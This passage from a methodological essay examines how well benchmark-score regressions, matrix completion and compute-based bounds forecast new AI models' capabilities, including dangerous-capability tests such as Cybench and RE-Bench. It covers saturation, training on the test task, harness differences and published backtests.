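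Zhang and colleagues also estimated the boundary over a longer period, using size and release date together. Between the earliest and latest dates in their data, the boundary for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. A forecast based on size alone and fitted at the earliest date would have been far too low for mathematics by the latest.

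A regression on benchmark scores should be less vulnerable than this, because a method that improves mathematics will also raise the mathematics scores used as predictors. The regression is still vulnerable when a method improves something the predictors don't cover. Expensive tests of dangerous capabilities often measure such things, because there would be little reason to run a test if the benchmarks already covered what it measures.

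### Benchmarks at their ceiling

A benchmark can also stop working as a predictor when models score close to its maximum, which is called saturation. If the coefficient is 0.5 and the best old model scored 96%, this benchmark can raise a new model's forecast by at most 2 points over the old model's, however much better the new model is. The forecasts then bunch together while the target scores keep rising. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study by Akhtar and colleagues that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

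A logistic scale helps for a while because it stretches small differences near the top. But on a 200-question test, the step from 97% to 99% is only four questions, which could be due to luck or a few mislabelled answers. The logistic scale magnifies this noise along with any real difference. A score of 100% has no finite value on the scale. If some questions are faulty, as in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the practical ceiling may be well below 100%.

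When a benchmark becomes too easy, a harder one can replace it, but older models may never have been tested on the new one. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* describes a way to estimate capability from how models solve the easy questions. A language model compares pairs of solutions and judges which shows more capability. The experiments used only questions that the three best earlier models had all answered correctly, and only correct solutions to them, so scores could not distinguish the models. For 16 later models, the method's predictions of capability on harder questions had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for guessing the average of the earlier models. The method can still fail on a new generation, since in an earlier period it badly underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

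### Training on the test task

New models can score higher on a benchmark because their training resembled it more closely, even if no questions leaked. A developer might include multiple-choice exercises in the training data, or choose between data sources by checking which gives better benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more systematic method, which ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trains on the closest. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the questions, so the method does not amount to copying the test.

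Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, which they first released in 2024, measured how much this matters. They took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them at November 2023, about when developers began to describe such practices in their technical reports. They scored every model on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and fitted

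$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r$$

Here A is accuracy, C is training compute, r is the accuracy from guessing, and c_e is the point at which models begin to beat guessing. N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same compute. It estimates how much the relation between compute and score shifted between generations.

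They then fine-tuned (further trained) all 56 models on the same data for each kind of task, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. After this training, the newer models' advantage almost disappeared.

| Advantage at equal compute, in points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer over older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer over older models, after equal fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
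| Older models with fine-tuning over the same models without it | 8.6 | 22.3 |

The last row comes from a separate experiment in which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned only copies of older models. This produced a gap about as large as the one between the generations, which supports their explanation.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested MMLU in a different format. The usual version lists four answers and asks the model to pick a letter. The "cloze" version instead checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. With cloze scoring, the newer models' advantage on MMLU fell to less than a point. ARC and HellaSwag normally use cloze scoring, and the newer models had no clear advantage on them. When the researchers rewrote both as multiple-choice tests, an advantage of 11 to 12 points appeared. Newer models had mostly become better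 at multiple-choice questions, and memorised answers would not explain why their advantage depended on the format.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Training an older model on hundreds of thousands of worked mathematics problems could teach it both mathematics and the test format, so equal scores afterwards don't show that the older and newer models were equally capable before. The multiple-choice evidence is stronger because the format changed while the questions stayed the same.

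*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) later supported the main finding but also found that the adjustment depends on the data chosen for it. One small model's score on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, varied by more than 16 points depending on the source of the 1,000 examples used to fine-tune it. The paper's alternative uses reinforcement learning, first on a single example with a known answer and then on the benchmark's own questions, rewarding the model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Changing the single example changed the results by less than a point.

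Wang and Heckel applied this adjustment to a base model with 7 billion parameters and to versions that other researchers had trained for mathematical reasoning. The published scores of these versions were about 27 points higher on average than the base model's, but the gap nearly vanished after the adjustment. Many of the versions had received much the same treatment, so the result may show how quickly a base model can catch up rather than what it could do before. One version, which had learned from the output of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead, so greater familiarity with the task doesn't account for every gain.

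The direction of the forecast error depends on which tests the new models' training resembled. Suppose the coefficient for GSM8K is 0.5 and new models gain 19 points on it from familiarity alone. If the target is unaffected, the forecast will be 9.5 points too high. If developers have instead trained on tasks like the target, the forecast will be too low. Fine-tuning every model on the same data before testing could correct for this. Among the older models, it also raised the R² of a straight-line fit between MMLU scores and the logarithm of compute from 0.63 to 0.95. But it requires suitable data and the ability to train every model in the table, and outside forecasters can rarely train the leading ones.

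### Changed measurement

Sometimes the relation shifts only because testers have changed how they measure. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games that a model has to work out without instructions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with one of two harnesses and 99.9% with the other.

The standard harness gives every developer's models the same basic interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work. The two best scores also come from different reasoning settings, but this doesn't explain the difference between them.

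| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning off and OpenAI's features on than at maximum effort without the features. OpenAI had noticed the effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

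ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and the other to find out what a model can do with its developer's own tools. Both uses are valid, but mixing the scores in one column of a table makes the comparison misleading. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Of the apparent 92-point gain, 37 points come from the change of harness. If ARC-AGI-3 were a predictor with a coefficient of 0.3, those 37 points alone would raise the forecast for Astra by 11 points.

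Anyone compiling benchmark scores has to decide how to handle settings such as reasoning effort and the company hosting the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines 59 benchmarks into a general capability index for 264 models, using each model's highest score on each benchmark across these settings. It also rescales the scores. On a benchmark of four-option questions, guessing earns about 25%, so Epoch counts 25% as zero, and a score of 40% becomes 20%. If a benchmark has a known share of faulty items, Epoch treats the highest achievable score as 100%. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of its Tier 1 to 3 items, so a score of 40% would become about 70%.

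The rescaling makes comparisons between benchmarks fairer. Epoch takes each model's highest score to capture the upper end of what it can do. This is sensible for that purpose, but it can create a small shift in a regression. Astra has six reasoning settings, while many older models had one. If the six settings were equally good and each score had random noise of 2 points, the highest of the six would be about 2.5 points too high on average, while an older model's single score would not have this bias.

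A larger problem arises if the predictors and the target use different settings. Astra's scores with the standard harness average 45% across all six settings, and the best is 63%. Forecasts will probably be too high if they use the best score on a cheap benchmark to predict an expensive test that evaluators will run once at a default setting, unless the data for older models have the same mismatch. For a dangerous capability, it is usually better to run the expensive test at the model's best setting too, since a malicious user could do the same.

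### What more data, shrinkage and a logistic curve can mend

The usual statistical remedies deal with only some of these problems.

| Cause of the error | More old models | Shrinkage | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise coefficients | Yes | Yes, with some bias | No |
| A line fitted to a curve | A little | No | Yes, if the shape is right |
| Benchmark at its ceiling | No | No | Only just below the ceiling |
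| New training method | No | No | No |
| Training on the test task | No | No | No |
| Changed measurement | No | No | No |

For the model that is 3 standard deviations higher on one benchmark, using 200 old models instead of 20 would reduce the standard error from 2.3σ to 1.2σ. Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.1 would reduce it to about 1.5σ without more data. But it does this by halving the coefficients in the directions where the benchmarks diverge, which introduces bias that the standard error doesn't include.

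Changed measurement is in principle the easiest of the remaining causes to fix, because someone can rerun the old models with the new harness. Rerunning old models can't correct for a new training method, so in that case the forecaster needs at least one target result from the new generation.

In the example with eight old models, suppose the first new model scores 22 points above its forecast on the expensive test. Adding 22 points to the other two forecasts changes them from 18 and 20 points too low to 4 and 2 points too high. That one result improves the forecasts more than any number of old models could. The correction works this well because the shift was about the same for all three models. If the new method had helped strong models more than weak ones, the forecaster would need results from at least two new models with well-separated benchmark scores to estimate the new slope.

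With more results, an analyst can test for a shift by adding an indicator for newer models, like the θ of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues did this to check whether models released after AIME 2025, a mathematics exam, scored higher on it than their MATH-500 scores predicted, perhaps because the questions were in their training data. Across 90 models, the estimated shift was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15), and they concluded that they could not rule out a modest effect. When a test is expensive, a forecaster may have only two or three new results, which could reveal a shift of 20 points but probably not one of 5.

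## Tests on later and stronger models

In a backtest, the analyst fits an equation to models released before some date and compares its forecasts with later models' scores. Some researchers split the models by strength instead, fitting to weak models and predicting strong ones. Although new models are usually stronger, the two splits can miss different errors. A small model from 2024 may count as weak even though its developer used newer methods than the makers of a large 2023 model, so the equation is then fitted partly to models built with newer methods. A split by date keeps those models out of the fit, but it may require little extrapolation, because developers keep releasing small, cheap models alongside their best ones.

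### Predicting strong models from weak ones

Ruan and colleagues fitted their three-component equation to the 47 of their 77 base models that had used no more training compute than the smallest Llama-2 model, then predicted the other 30. They also calculated the components and filled in missing scores from the 47 weaker models alone, so the fit used no information about the stronger models.

Four of the targets were tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent", meaning that small models do little better than guessing and larger ones suddenly succeed. The tasks were subtracting three-digit numbers, multiplying two-digit numbers, unscrambling words, and answering questions in Persian. The forecasts were close to the stronger models' scores, even when the weak models had scored only slightly above chance. An equation based on training compute alone had a much larger squared error on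 the strong models and also fitted the weak ones worse.

Forecasting strong models' scores from weak models' scores is hard because small errors at the bottom of the logistic curve become large ones in the middle. Suppose a typical weak model sits at −3 inside the logistic curve, which means a score of about 5%, and a strong model is four units more capable. With the right slope, the forecast for the strong model is 73%. If the estimated slope is 10% too low, the forecast is 65%, and if it is 20% too low, 55%. A close match between forecast and actual scores in the middle of the curve is therefore good evidence that one curve describes both groups.

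The comparison with training compute is less impressive. The compute baseline did not adjust for differences between model families, although in the test by Cai and colleagues, adding a constant for each family cut the error of a compute-based forecast by about two-thirds. The same adjustment was possible here for any family with models in both the fitting data and the test data. Llama-2, for example, had its smallest model in the fitting data and its larger ones in the test data. Beating the adjusted baseline would have been better evidence that the benchmark scores were needed.

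Splitting models by compute also doesn't guarantee that the held-out models score higher on the target task. On the arithmetic tasks, many models below the original compute threshold already had nearly perfect scores, which would have made the forecasts trivial. Ruan and colleagues therefore lowered the threshold to a quarter of its value for those tasks.

They used the same split to test whether prompting techniques would keep helping as models improved. One technique, chain of thought, shows the model worked examples so that it writes out its reasoning before answering. Another, self-consistency, samples several such answers (five in this test) and combines them. They fitted a separate curve for each technique on a set of mathematical word problems, and the curves fitted to weaker models predicted the stronger models' scores fairly accurately. Chain of thought helped more as models got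 stronger, and self-consistency added less. A forecast can therefore still hold when testers change how they run a model, provided they have also tested the older models that way.

The two tests that used models as agents were the closest to dangerous capabilities. They included commercial models whose compute was secret, so Ruan and colleagues withheld the top tenth of models by performance from the fit. These were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other. The forecasts were close to the actual scores, even though the withheld models scored more than 10 points higher than any model in the fit.

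Two of these three results are for GPT-4. A poor method that came close half the time would come close on all three about one time in eight, or more often if its errors on GPT-4 were related. R² is uninformative with so few cases. With a single withheld model, R² measured against the new models' mean is undefined, because the total sum of squares is zero. Ruan and colleagues reported mean squared error instead, partly because their test sets were small.

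### An equation published in advance

A strength split uses models that already exist, so the analyst can try several versions of a method and report the one that works. To guard against this, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted equations in May 2024 and committed to checking them on new models four months later.

By 1 September 2024 they had collected 20 models released after the paper, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2-72B, which were among the most capable models with public weights at the time. They report that the equations also extrapolated accurately to these new models.

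They had registered the equations but not the scores, so to forecast Llama 3.1's performance they first had to run it on the ordinary benchmarks and put those results into the equation. A developer with a finished model and an expensive test still to run is in the same position. The forecast doesn't show that anyone could have predicted in May how good the best model of September would be.

This check is the cleanest of the tests here, but it was fairly easy. Training methods had only four months to change, and the first reasoning models came out later. Some target scores were also close to the maximum. If small models could already subtract three-digit numbers almost perfectly, a forecast near 100% for a model with 405 billion parameters was unlikely to be far off. The two non-arithmetic tasks are therefore better evidence.

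### New models with a few known scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a larger test, split by release date, with BenchPress, the matrix-completion method they had tested on randomly hidden scores. The test covered 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to GPT-5.1 in November 2025. For each one, they fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, revealed 1, 5 or 10 of the new model's scores at random, and predicted the rest. They repeated this with ten random draws. The number of older models grew from 23 for DeepSeek-R1 to 59 for GPT-5.1.

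They chose this window before looking at any errors, using only release dates and the number of scores available. Each model needed more than 20 scores so that enough would remain hidden after ten were revealed. The table gives the median absolute error, in points, for five of the models and for the whole group.

| Model | Scores in the table | 1 revealed | 5 revealed | 10 revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
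| DeepSeek-R1 | 40 | 12.0 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23 | 10.6 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Median of all 27 | 34 | 9.20 | 4.83 | 2.57 |

With five known scores, the typical error is about the same as in the random tests. This is encouraging because most of these models belong to a generation that barely appeared in the table when the window opened.

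The median errors reported for ten revealed scores understate BenchPress's typical error, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos counted each revealed score as a forecast with zero error. Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores. When ten of them count as zero, the median is the 11th smallest error, which is the smallest among the 11 scores that BenchPress predicted. The reported 0.5 points is therefore the error of its best forecast for that model. For Claude Opus 4, which has 23 scores, the reported median is the second-smallest error among the 13 predicted scores.

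The distortion is small for a model with many scores. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the reported median with ten scores revealed is the 30th smallest of 69 real errors, close to the true median, which is the 35th. The model's error is 5.7 points, more than twice the median for the group. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only other models with more than 60 scores, both have errors of 4.2 points.

If the errors on a model's hidden scores roughly follow a bell curve, one can roughly estimate the median error on those scores alone from the reported figure. Doing this for all 27 models gives group medians of about 9.5, 6 and 5 points for 1, 5 and 10 revealed scores. The first few known scores still help a lot, but going from five to ten reduces the median error by roughly 1 point instead of the reported 2.3, which might change a developer's mind about paying for five more benchmarks.

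The results also lack a baseline. In the random tests, guessing each benchmark's mean gave a median error of 10.0 points. The error of 9.2 points with one revealed score is only slightly lower, but the two errors were measured on different sets of models, and the older models' mean may be a worse guess for a new and stronger model. Obvious baselines would have been the score of the most similar older model or of the same developer's previous model.

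### How much hindsight remained

A backtest is fair only if it uses information the forecaster could have had at the time. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the rank and the penalty using the full table of May 2026, which included all 27 of the models they later treated as unseen. This probably made little difference. Rank 2 also came out best in their check with the newest 17 models held out, and changing the penalty tenfold in either direction raised the error on randomly chosen validation scores by less than half a point. A stronger penalty might still work better on a table with only 23 older models, and tests on the full table wouldn't show that.

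The dates of the scores may matter more. The cut-off applies to when a model was released, not when it was tested, so an older model's row can contain results published long after the target's release. For example, the table includes mathematics contests held in 2026, although every target came out in 2025. A forecaster on the day of a target's release would not have had older models' scores on those contests, or known which benchmarks would collect enough scores by May 2026 to stay in the table.

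The error also excludes hidden scores that BenchPress couldn't forecast. This would happen with a benchmark that no older model in the table had been tested on. New benchmarks often appear because the old ones no longer separate the best models, so the error may leave out some of the forecasts that a developer would most want.

The figure of about 6 points with five known scores is still a fair estimate for widely tested models on established benchmarks, but it is probably too optimistic for a test that only a few older models have taken.

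### Old data and unfamiliar models

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested whether forecasts depend on the age of the models in the training data. They sorted their 84 models by release date and divided them into thirds. They then predicted the scores of the newest third, with three scores revealed per model, once using only the oldest third as training data and once using only the middle third. The middle third gave better forecasts (p = 0.002). Both training sets had the same number of models, so sample size does not explain the difference.

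Worse forecasts could be a sign of generation shift, but they could also result from changes in which benchmarks are used. Because of these changes, the oldest models share fewer benchmarks with the newest, which would worsen the forecasts even if the relation between the benchmarks had stayed the same. To separate the two explanations, an analyst would have to limit both fits to the same benchmarks and the same number of scores.

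When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid scores at random, models with higher scores were easier to predict than weak ones, and reasoning models were easier to predict than the rest. Predictions got worse when they removed every other model whose scores closely tracked the target's. They connect this with *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025), by Guanhua Zhang, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt, which found that predictions are reliable only when the new model performs similarly to the models used for fitting, a condition that the best model of a new generation is the least likely to meet.

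With scores hidden at random in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, Ruan and colleagues' method had a median error of 5.9 points when it used the eight benchmarks with the most scores, compared with 4.6 for BenchPress. The error rose to 12.2 when Zeng and Papailiopoulos filled in the whole sparse table first. But they say Ruan and colleagues' approach is better suited to predicting a stronger model from weaker ones alone, when the table has no model of comparable strength. That seems plausible, because a fitted curve can extend past the data. Still, the claim rests on a judgement about the methods' designs, since none of these papers compared the two on that task.

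### Upper bounds from training compute

Zhang and colleagues fitted upper bounds to benchmark scores with a single predictor, the compute used for the base model. Different developers tune the same base model in many ways, so its compute can't predict which of the resulting models will do best, though it may still predict the upper end of their range of scores.

They drew the bound with

$$q(z)=y_0+\frac{L}{1+e^{-(a+bz)}}$$

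where z is the logarithm of compute, y₀ is the lowest level of the bound, L is how far it can rise, and a and b set where and how steeply it does so. Least squares would put this curve through the middle of the scores. To put it near the top, they used quantile regression, which charges different prices for errors in the two directions. In a simplified version of their cost, a score 10 points above the curve costs 9.8 and a score 10 points below it costs 0.2.

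Raising the curve by one point reduces the total penalty by 0.98 for every model above it and increases it by 0.02 for every model below it. The total penalty is lowest when these changes balance, which happens when 2% of models lie above the curve, so the fitted curve estimates the 98th percentile.

The bound was tested three times between July 2024 and March 2025, each time on the following quarter's models. The obvious baseline is a flat bound that ignores compute.

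| Average over six benchmarks and three tests | Flat bound | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the share of models below the bound, same period | 4.1 points | 1.8 points |
| The same error, next period | 3.6 points | 2.2 points |

The curve still beat the flat bound in the period after the one it was fitted to, but its lead shrank from 2.3 points to 1.4. Measured by the loss that the fit minimises, its lead shrank only slightly, from 24% to 21%.

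The target was for 98% of new models to fall below the bound. That share cannot exceed 100%, so an error in the safe direction is at most 2 points. Since the average error was 2.2 points, more than 4% of the new models must have exceeded the bound in some cases, over twice the intended share. That is a large miss for a regulator who wants to know how often a model will be more capable than expected.

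The bound was too low mainly on hard mathematics problems and, to a lesser extent, on following instructions. The other four benchmarks were stable.

The tests covered only short gaps and amounts of compute already seen, so they don't show whether the bound holds for a model larger than any before it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a new type of training recipe could raise the attainable score without extra compute, and that the bound would then need refitting. This would show up as too many models scoring above the bound, so it could be detected only once those models exist.

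### Forecasts from solutions to easy questions

Unlike the tests above, which all use scores or compute, *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* uses a language model to compare pairs of correct solutions to easy questions. The judge compares each new model's solutions with those of seven or eight reference models from the previous six months. A regression fitted to those reference models converts the verdicts into a capability estimate, so its coefficients are based on very few models.

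The target is a capability score from item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. In its simplest version, a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and the chance follows a logistic curve as the difference between them changes. For models from late 2025 and early 2026, the judge's squared error of 0.26 corresponds to about half a unit of ability. An underestimate of that size would turn a true 50% chance into a forecast of 38%. The baseline, which guesses the reference models' average, has a squared error of 1.37, and an underestimate of the corresponding size would turn 50% into 24%.

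Other ways of reading the solutions did worse. Measuring features such as length gave an error of 0.86. Scoring each solution separately, or converting it into numbers with a text-embedding model, gave 1.01. None of the three was significantly better than the baseline once the test accounted for uncertainty in their forecasts.

The average over two recent half-years hides how unstable the method was further back. For mathematics and science, the researchers repeated the test in five consecutive half-years, from early 2024 to early 2026. Pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten cases:

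| Subject | Half-years with no gain over the baseline |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Early 2024, early 2025, early 2026 |
| Science | Late 2024 |

Failing to beat the baseline doesn't always mean a large error, because the new models may have been close to the old average. But the judges clearly failed in early 2025, when they underestimated the first reasoning models. The methods based on simple features did worst, and their errors jumped in both subjects. Reasoning models write far more, so length probably no longer tracked ability as it had among older models.

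The early 2026 results are harder to explain this way, since the reference models for that period already included reasoning models. With only eight target models per half-year, chance could also have affected the results considerably. The method did consistently well in programming and cybersecurity, but those tests begin only in late 2025 because too few earlier models had results on the benchmarks. They therefore don't cover the change that caused the biggest failures in mathematics and science.

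Removing the models' reasoning from the solutions raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62 in programming, from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. Developers of leading commercial models often don't reveal this reasoning, so an outside evaluator would frequently have to use the less accurate version.

### A rising trend that levelled off

In another example, from outside capability testing, Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that neural networks trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world in the same way. Part of their evidence was that stronger language models organised captions more like a vision model organised the matching images. They used a language model's strength to predict how similar its internal representations were to the vision model's.

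They measured similarity with 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten others that the vision model placed nearest to it. They did the same for its caption with the language model, and counted how many neighbours the two lists shared. One pair of models scored 0.135, so a little over one neighbour in ten was the same.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) reran the original test with more recent language models and benchmarks, and found that the rise in similarity levelled off. A straight line through the older models would therefore tend to overestimate the similarity of the strongest new ones, even if it fitted the older ones well.

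Part of the problem was how similarity was measured. When Koepke and colleagues searched for neighbours among a million images instead of 1,024, the link between model strength and similarity became much weaker. In a small collection, two models can agree on a neighbour because the collection contains nothing closer. The old trend may partly reflect this coarse agreement, which stronger models could not keep improving.

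This result is about similarity between representations rather than a capability, and it gives no error rate for forecasts of test scores. Here the regression overestimated the new models, whereas the regressions in the other examples underestimated new reasoning models. Adding a few points to every forecast to correct for past underestimates would have made this one worse.

### What separates success from failure

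The errors are in different units, so the tests can't be ranked by size of error. Comparing what the forecaster knew about each new model is more useful.

| Test | New models | What the forecaster knew about them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues, strength split | 30 with more training compute | Nearly all of eight benchmark scores | Much better than compute alone |
| Ruan and colleagues, agents | GPT-4 and Claude 2 | Seven benchmark scores | Close, in three cases |
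| Ruan and colleagues, published equations | 20 released within four months | Benchmark scores | Reported as accurate |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 27 released during 2025 | 1, 5 or 10 scores | Median error of about 9.5, 6 and 5 points after correction; no baseline |
| Zhang and colleagues | Those of the next quarter | Training compute | Stable on four of six benchmarks, too low on mathematics |
| *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* | Eight in each half-year | Correct solutions to easy questions | Good recently; no gain in four of ten mathematics and science tests |
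| Koepke and colleagues | Recent language models | Strength as a language model | Earlier rise levelled off |

The forecasts held up best when the forecaster had the new model's results on tests that were still hard for it. A score on a hard benchmark directly reflects the benefit of a new training method, so a regression can include that benefit in its forecasts for related tests. Compute gives no information about how a developer trained a model, and correct answers to easy questions give only indirect information.

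DeepSeek-R1, one of the first reasoning models, came out in January 2025. Given five of R1's scores, BenchPress predicted its others with a median error of 7.2 points, the second-highest of the 27 but not out of line with the rest. In the same half-year, judging solutions to easy questions failed in mathematics. BenchPress probably did better because the five scores could include hard tests on which R1 had pulled ahead, while the judge was given only questions that the best older models could already answer. The comparison is rough because the targets differ and the BenchPress table already contained one leading reasoning model, OpenAI's o1.

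This also explains why one known score is not enough. A single high score could mean that the model is better at everything or only at that task. With five scores spread over several subjects, the regression can begin to distinguish these cases. A developer who suspects that a new method has improved one skill should include at least one known score that measures it, instead of choosing the known scores at random as the backtest did.

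These tests cover roughly one major change in training methods, the arrival of reasoning models, so they provide less evidence about new generations than the number of models suggests. If the next change affects scores differently, the 27 models from 2025 will count as closer to one past case than to 27. Testing more models from 2025 would give a more precise estimate of that year's error but little information about the next change.

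Almost all the targets were ordinary benchmarks, with results from dozens of models and closely related benchmarks among the predictors. The agent tests come closest to testing forecasts of a dangerous capability, but they used the fewest withheld models. An expensive test of, say, help with biological weapons would have a short history, few related benchmarks and perhaps no recent result, conditions that were mostly absent from the successful backtests.

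## Forecasts of dangerous capabilities

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts of January 2026 scores on three tests that come closer to measuring dangerous capabilities than ordinary benchmarks do. Anyone can now compare those forecasts with the actual scores.

All three tests require a model to work as an agent, taking many steps with software tools. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems set by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 matches human experts. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems taken from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. Many developers treat the automation of AI research as a hazard,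 and a model would need the skills tested by RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified to do it, though fixing bugs isn't dangerous in itself.

### From release date to test score

Pimpale and colleagues' two-step method starts with a straight line from the release date t to a measure of general capability z:

$$z = c\,t + d$$

For z, they used Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. As with chess ratings, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. The second step uses the same kind of logistic curve that Ruan and colleagues used, but with the rating as its only predictor, so the sum inside the curve is az + b. The curve's ceiling was 1 for the two tests scored in percentages. For RE-Bench it was 1.67, an estimate of the best achievable score.

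An example with invented numbers shows how the steps combine. Suppose the best model at the start of 2025 has a rating of 1,300 and scores 20%, which puts the sum inside the curve at −1.4. If the top rating rises by 80 points a year and every 50 points add one unit to the sum, the sum is 0.2 a year later and the forecast is 55%. The forecast would be 65% if the top rating rose by 100 points, and 45% if it rose by 60. A modest error in the first step therefore changes the final forecast a lot when the curve is steep.

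Fitting one curve to weak and strong models assumes that rating and score are related in the same way for both. A generation shift would break this assumption.

### How a backtest chose the method

They compared six methods on 38 models with public weights and six ordinary benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the root mean squared error, in percentage points, on frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten.

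| Capability measure in the middle | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (straight to the target) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component of benchmark scores | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The method with the lowest error used the principal component, but many leading models lacked some of the benchmark scores needed to compute it. Pimpale and colleagues chose the method with the second-lowest error, which predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date and then the target from that rating, because nearly every leading model had a public Elo rating.

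They also tested the second step alone, assuming the forecaster already knew each new model's rating. The error across all models was 8.0 points, compared with 14.6 for a curve fitted directly to the date. This test is closer to the situation of a developer with a finished model, and its result supports using information about the model itself.

The backtest gives fairly weak support for the forecasts that followed. Some test periods were only two months long, whereas the forecasts looked about eleven months ahead. Few models in each period were on the frontier, so the gap between 8.2 and 9.5 points could easily be noise. None of the six benchmarks tested models as agents. Some scores also look wrong. Qwen2.5-72B scored 1% on the hard mathematics benchmark, while its predecessor, Qwen2-72B, scored 38%. The marking software may have failed to read the newer model's answers.

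### Low and high elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. For agents, much of this work goes into the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench with a deliberately simple scaffold. It gave the models a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and it stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process). Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with this scaffold, compared with 62.2% with the best public scaffold for that model.

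The researchers therefore made two forecasts for each of these tests. They fitted the low-elicitation forecast only to their own runs, and the high-elicitation forecast to those runs plus public leaderboard results. For RE-Bench, they had METR's scores for eight models. METR had put little effort into elicitation, so the researchers made only a low-elicitation forecast.

Three of the 17 models had no Elo rating, so the forecasters could fit the curve to at most 14. No model scored above 20% on Cybench with the simple scaffold, so they had to infer the upper part of the curve from its lower end.

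### How the forecasts turned out

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best results as of the end of 2025 and the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people. The survey ran at about the time Pimpale and colleagues were working, so it is a useful baseline.

| Test | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Survey median | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
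| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The best published results come from developers and testers who tried to get high scores, so it is fairer to compare them with the high-elicitation forecasts. Pimpale and colleagues' high-elicitation forecasts were 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench, slightly closer than the survey median on both. All these forecasts were much better than assuming no progress, since the best Cybench score when the survey began was 35%.

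The Cybench error matters most here, because Cybench is the only one of the three benchmarks that directly tests a dangerous skill, and because the forecast of 66% was below the actual score of 82%. Differences in test conditions probably don't explain the error. Anthropic runs only 35 of the 40 tasks because of limits in its infrastructure, according to *Cybench*, a page that summarises results on the benchmark. If the 82% came from such a subset, and the model would have failed all five missing tasks, its score on the full test would be 72%, which is still above the forecast.

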